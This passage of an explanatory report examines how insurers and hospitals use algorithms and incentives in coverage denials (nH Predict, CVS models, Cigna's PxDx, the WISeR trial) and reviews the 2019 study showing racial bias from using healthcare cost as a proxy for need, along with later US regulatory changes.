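Insurers reversed other reviewers' denials on appeal nearly as often as naviHealth's. The rate was roughly 92 per cent, assuming people appealed all denials equally often. This suggests a fault in first reviews across the industry. The inspector general asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicare, to address it, and CMS neither clearly accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

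Changes over time are harder to interpret. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6 per cent of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2022, nine times its rate in 2019, the year naviHealth started work. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, which may have contributed. In June 2024 the rate was 12.9 per cent. If coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admissions by then, removing it hadn't lowered the rate.

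UnitedHealth Group says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals. UnitedHealthcare still denied 66 per cent of requests for care in them, while 16 smaller insurers averaged 41 per cent, according to the senators' letter. An insurer can therefore deny a great deal of care without this algorithm. The AHA, a hospital association, reports that insurers as a group reversed 43 per cent of appealed denials for these hospitals, far below the rate for nursing facilities. These figures don't measure how many denials were wrong.

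Insurers and contractors denied 40 per cent of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent for everyone else. Part of the gap may have medical reasons, since a nursing home already provides some care. But long-term residents are often frail or have dementia, and many would struggle to appeal on their own.

### What insurers counted

The Senate investigators obtained internal documents showing that CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company thought it should deny. In testing, the rate of these "mistake" approvals was ten times higher for care after a hospital stay than for hospital admissions.

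CVS calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient facilities. In 2022 it put off a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". It also used AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities, at first expecting to save about $4 million a year. Within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years.

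These documents are good evidence that CVS gave money a large weight. They don't show that it ignored medical need, because a presentation about savings will naturally focus on savings, and some of the care may have been unnecessary. The investigators also worked for one party's senators. Still, managers who reject a model because it approves too much have knowingly chosen a trade-off.

At current appeal rates, an insurer that counted only its own spending would benefit from denying everyone. A denial stands unless the patient appeals and wins, which happens in 0.18 × 0.95, or about 17 per cent of cases. Denying a $16,000 stay therefore saves an average of about $13,300, less any spending on home care instead. No insurer in the review denied everyone, so medical criteria, regulators or fear of lawsuits must impose some limits.

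Predictions about appeals would make such an objective harsher on the people least able to appeal. With the same 95 per cent success rate for appeals, denying a patient who has a 90 per cent chance of appealing saves $2,320 on average, while denying one who has a 2 per cent chance saves almost $15,700. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials of post-hospital care would lead patients to appeal, and which appeals they would win. The company could have used the same predictions to correct weak denials before sending them out or to deny patients who were unlikely to complain.

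### Cigna's matching rule

Cigna's PxDx system shows that an insurer can deny care in bulk without a forecast or an optimiser. PxDx compares the code for a test or procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is on Cigna's list, the claim can go through. Otherwise, the system groups it with other claims for a doctor to deny.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it applies after patients have received care. Because of that timing, a denial can leave a patient with an unexpected bill but can't force her out of a nursing facility.

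People at Cigna still had to decide which pairs belonged on the list. Leaving off a useful test for a rare condition saves money at the expense of the few patients who have it, and that decision does not appear as a weight in any formula. PxDx does not optimise an objective, so a better objective would be little help. A doctor who opened the patient's file might have spotted the exceptions. Customers in California are suing over the system, and a *Minute Order* (2026) gives them until 15 October to ask to represent others.

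### Paying reviewers from the savings

In January 2026, the federal government began testing a more explicit financial incentive in traditional Medicare through a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. Private companies use AI and other tools to review requests for certain services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. The trial excludes emergency care and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk.

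CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avoid, and adjusts the payment for quality, speed and the experience of patients and providers. A licensed clinician must make the final decision to refuse a request. Who set the trade-off is much clearer here than with nH Predict, because CMS wrote the payment terms.

The terms still give a reviewer a financial reason to deny care. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company receives 10 per cent of avoided spending and a procedure costs $20,000. A denial that stands earns the company $2,000, and an approval earns nothing. If auditors check one denial in 20, the penalty for a wrongful denial would have to exceed $40,000 before a company that cared only about money would lose by issuing one. A quality adjustment therefore has to be large when auditors check few decisions. Penalties that are too large, however, would lead companies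 to approve wasteful procedures to stay safe.

A fall in spending could come from stopping useless operations, from refusing useful ones or from doctors giving up on the paperwork. To tell these apart, CMS would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones, and find out what happened to the patients.

### Whether a clinician's review helps

Most rules on AI in coverage decisions require a person to judge the individual case. Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and consider the patient's own circumstances. A doctor or other suitably qualified professional must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In February 2024 guidance, CMS told insurers that an algorithm may help predict a patient's length of stay, but the prediction alone can't justify ending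 coverage.

Several states have passed similar laws for other kinds of health insurance. California has required a licensed clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary since January 2025, and it bars tools from relying solely on group data. Texas has banned automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part, since September 2025. Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually since July 2026. These laws would probably not have helped Lokken, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage.

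UnitedHealth says it already meets this standard. "We only approve using AI. We never deny using AI," an executive told reporters, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026). Under such a policy, software can't issue a denial, but it still influences who might receive one. Suppose software approves 800 of 1,000 requests and doctors deny 140 of the other 200. All 140 denials fall on people whose requests the software declined to approve, and if the doctors know the software passed over these requests, they may start out suspicious.

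The evidence that review by a clinician protects patients is mixed. The company says a doctor made every naviHealth denial, but insurers reversed 97 per cent of those that people appealed. Reviewers on appeal may have had more records, more time or a different view of the criteria than the first doctor, and a law that requires only a clinician's signature guarantees none of these.

Software can also change how clinicians work without replacing them. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee approved a tool after hearing that it cut six to ten minutes from the average review, although a doctor or nurse still had to check the evidence. In tests of another tool that year, reviews were faster and denials increased. According to the committee's minutes, denials rose because the tool found evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, but a tool that searched as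 thoroughly for evidence in the patient's favour might have reduced denials instead.

An insurer could test the effect of a forecast by hiding it from a randomly chosen half of its coordinators and medical directors. If both halves ended coverage at the same time for similar patients, the forecast would have little influence, as UnitedHealth says. If patients had shorter stays when staff could see the forecast, independent doctors could judge whether those patients had been ready to leave.

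## Health spending used as a measure of medical need

Hospitals and health insurers also use forecasts to choose patients for extra help. Mistakes in these choices are harder to notice than denials of coverage, because a patient who is never offered this help gets no letter and has nothing to appeal.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that made such choices. They used records from 2013 to 2015, so the study describes the product at that time, not the tools now on sale.

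### What the score predicted

The algorithm picked patients for high-risk care management, a programme that gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, and hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to predict, they assume that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most.

The software used each patient's insurance records for the past year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the coming year, and hospitals treated that figure as a measure of need, which was itself a proxy for benefit.

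Patients with the top 3 per cent of scores qualified automatically. Doctors considered whether to enrol their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile. Predicted cost was the single objective for automatic enrolment. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year, and SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, gives 70 million for this product alone.

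### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. They compared the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, in Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic enrolment began, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. They estimated that the gap in blood sugar alone implied a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

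The researchers then simulated a correction. Whenever a white patient just above the cut-off for automatic selection was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A working tool could not be expected to reach the second figure, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance. The simulation also only replaced white patients with Black ones, so very sick white patients below the cut-off stayed out. When the researchers trained a model to forecast illness, 26.7 per cent of its top group were Black, which is still much higher than the 14.1 per cent in the top group of a cost model they trained in the same way.

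Counting the patients selected from each group would have missed the problem, because Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those selected, so the algorithm appeared to favour them. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* warns that standard measures of fairness can do harm when applied without regard to context. Requiring equal selection rates here would have made the problem worse by cutting the Black share of those selected to 11.9 per cent.

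### How an accurate forecast understated need

Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose, in round numbers, that each condition leads to $3,000 of care for a white patient and $2,400 for a Black patient, and that the programme admits anyone whose expected costs reach $12,000. A Black patient would then need five conditions to qualify, one more than a white patient.

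| Active conditions | Cost, white patient | Cost, Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9,000 | $7,200 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $9,600 |
| 5 | $15,000 | $12,000 |

A Black patient must have five health conditions to qualify, one more than a white patient, even though every spending forecast in the table is exactly right. More data or a better model would only reproduce this gap more accurately.

The model predicted costs almost equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5 per cent, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. The model met its stated objective, but the objective was wrong because spending was a misleading measure of medical need from the start. Goodhart's law usually describes a different problem, in which a measure fails once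 people optimise it.

Leaving race out of the inputs didn't prevent racial bias, because the inputs still included last year's costs. If a patient received only part of the diabetes treatment she needed last year, the system predicts from her low costs that she will need little care this year.

Average spending also hid the problem. Spending was higher for Black patients than for white patients, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, but Black patients were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. The shortfall in spending appears only after adjusting for this difference in health.

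Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit their illnesses being treated late. The study measures the spending gap well but doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

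### Three possible targets

The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost, since care management is partly meant to save money and insurers record costs carefully. The Society of Actuaries had also judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted spending.

To test the alternatives, the researchers trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the target, which is the quantity the model learns to predict. The table shows the share of all costs and illness accounted for by the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest, and how many of those patients were Black. Avoidable costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

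| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, and it raises spending on things like primary care and help at home. Even an insurer that cared only about savings would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs than total cost. Predicting avoidable costs also identifies more illness, so predicting total cost isn't Pareto-optimal with respect to savings and health. The manufacturer could have served both better by predicting avoidable costs, so some of the harm didn't come from putting money before health.

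Selecting patients by chronic conditions instead of avoidable cost involves a trade-off. The selected group then accounts for 1.8 percentage points more of the illness but 3.3 points less of the avoidable cost. More data won't settle which is better.

### The repair

After completing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which the paper doesn't name. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. After adjusting for risk score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients.

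The researchers and the company then tried a new target, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the same kind of data and training process, and still left out race. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent.

This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that replacing a bad single objective with a better one may be enough. The repaired system still ranked patients by one number and did not need separate scores or a hard constraint. A better objective could work here because the records already contained signs of illness, but it would have achieved little in Tempe, where the car never recognised the pedestrian.

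The 84 per cent refers to the scores, however, and the paper doesn't report whether anybody's health improved. The new index also depends on judgements, such as how much cost should still count. Even a plain count of conditions involves weighting, because it gives high blood pressure and cancer equal weight.

The count of conditions is also a proxy. It includes only diagnosed conditions, so people who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the repaired score still understates their need, and the test would understate the remaining bias because it relies on the same records.

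Even a perfect measure of illness wouldn't show which patients would benefit most from extra care. Suppose extra nursing would prevent one hospital stay every ten years for a patient with six conditions, and one every two years for a patient with three conditions and badly controlled diabetes. A ranking by illness would put the first patient ahead. A hospital could estimate the benefit directly by allocating some places in the nursing programme at random among patients near the cut-off, though some patients who missed out would have benefited.

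### Who found the fault

The manufacturer had the data to find this problem itself, as its replication showed. Instead, four researchers found it, who took no money from the company and had no contact with it until their analysis was complete. They could find it because they had the inputs, the scores, the target and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get. In the State Farm case, by contrast, the customers' lawyers were still trying to learn which tools existed.

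Doctors didn't correct the error either, although they could see information from the patients' records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and by the paper's test the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9 per cent. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so doctors weren't responsible for the whole shortfall. But review by clinicians is a weak safeguard if they don't know what the score leaves out.

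*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that several groups lacked the knowledge to catch the fault. Data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care affects costs, and compliance staff may not have known how to audit an algorithm for that effect. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, want developers to work with the people their algorithms affect. They propose that a rotating panel of these people and experts investigate the results. A patient on the panel could question whether a low bill means good health, even if they couldn't read code. If the panel rejected cost as the target, it would still have to choose another.

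### Since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues planned to keep working with the manufacturer, unpaid, so that a future version could use better measures of health. There is little public evidence of whether the manufacturer's customers received such a version.

An obvious objection to the study is that its patients came from one hospital. The researchers stress that the algorithm is typical of the industry, contrary to the report in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that they warned their findings might not apply elsewhere. The manufacturer's replication supports their claim for commercially insured patients, but it didn't include people on Medicare, who made up 29 per cent of the original sample.

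Routine checks for bias have been slow to develop. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that researchers have no agreed quantitative method for testing models already in use for bias. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, find that most repairs adjust the model or its thresholds, and few address the data behind it. They propose a measure based on learning curves, which track how a model improves as it sees more data. The 2019 repair supports their emphasis on data, since it changed what the model learned to predict without changing the training method.

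### American rules on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that the term covers anything that supports clinical decisions, from flowcharts to complex algorithms, and includes tools that assess a patient's risks. Fierce Healthcare reports that health insurers must also comply with the rule.

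The current text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, bars hospitals and insurers from discriminating through these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The duty to identify tools depends on a tool's inputs, but the fault in 2019 was in the algorithm's target. The algorithm used age and sex, though not race, so the duty would probably have covered it. But a hospital that examined how it affected women and older people might never have compared Black and white patients. The second and third duties wouldn't apply to a tool with the same target and no demographic inputs, though the general ban still would.

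A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on race, age and disability.

A second change matters more for a tool like this one. On 23 July, HHS (2026) announced the end of disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that those regulations had covered discriminatory effects as well as purposes. The change follows an executive order by President Trump, and the Department of Justice (2025) had already amended its own regulations in the same way.

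The 2024 rule on decision tools requires hospitals and insurers to follow the Title VI regulations, so the change probably weakens the rule. Its general ban on discrimination remains, but it's unclear whether regulators will apply that ban to unintended effects. The 2019 study describes a bias that arose inadvertently from a reasonable-looking choice, and a ban on only deliberate discrimination would be unlikely to cover it.

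Hospitals may also learn less about the tools they buy. The federal office that certifies health record software had required developers to provide "model cards", which describe how a predictive tool works. A rule published in October 2026 removes that requirement, along with the developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). HHS expects the rule as a whole to save more than $1.5 billion.

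The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and advises developers to check their remaining obligations under contracts and anti-discrimination law. A hospital that wants to know whether a "risk" score predicts illness or spending may therefore need a contract that requires the developer to disclose this.
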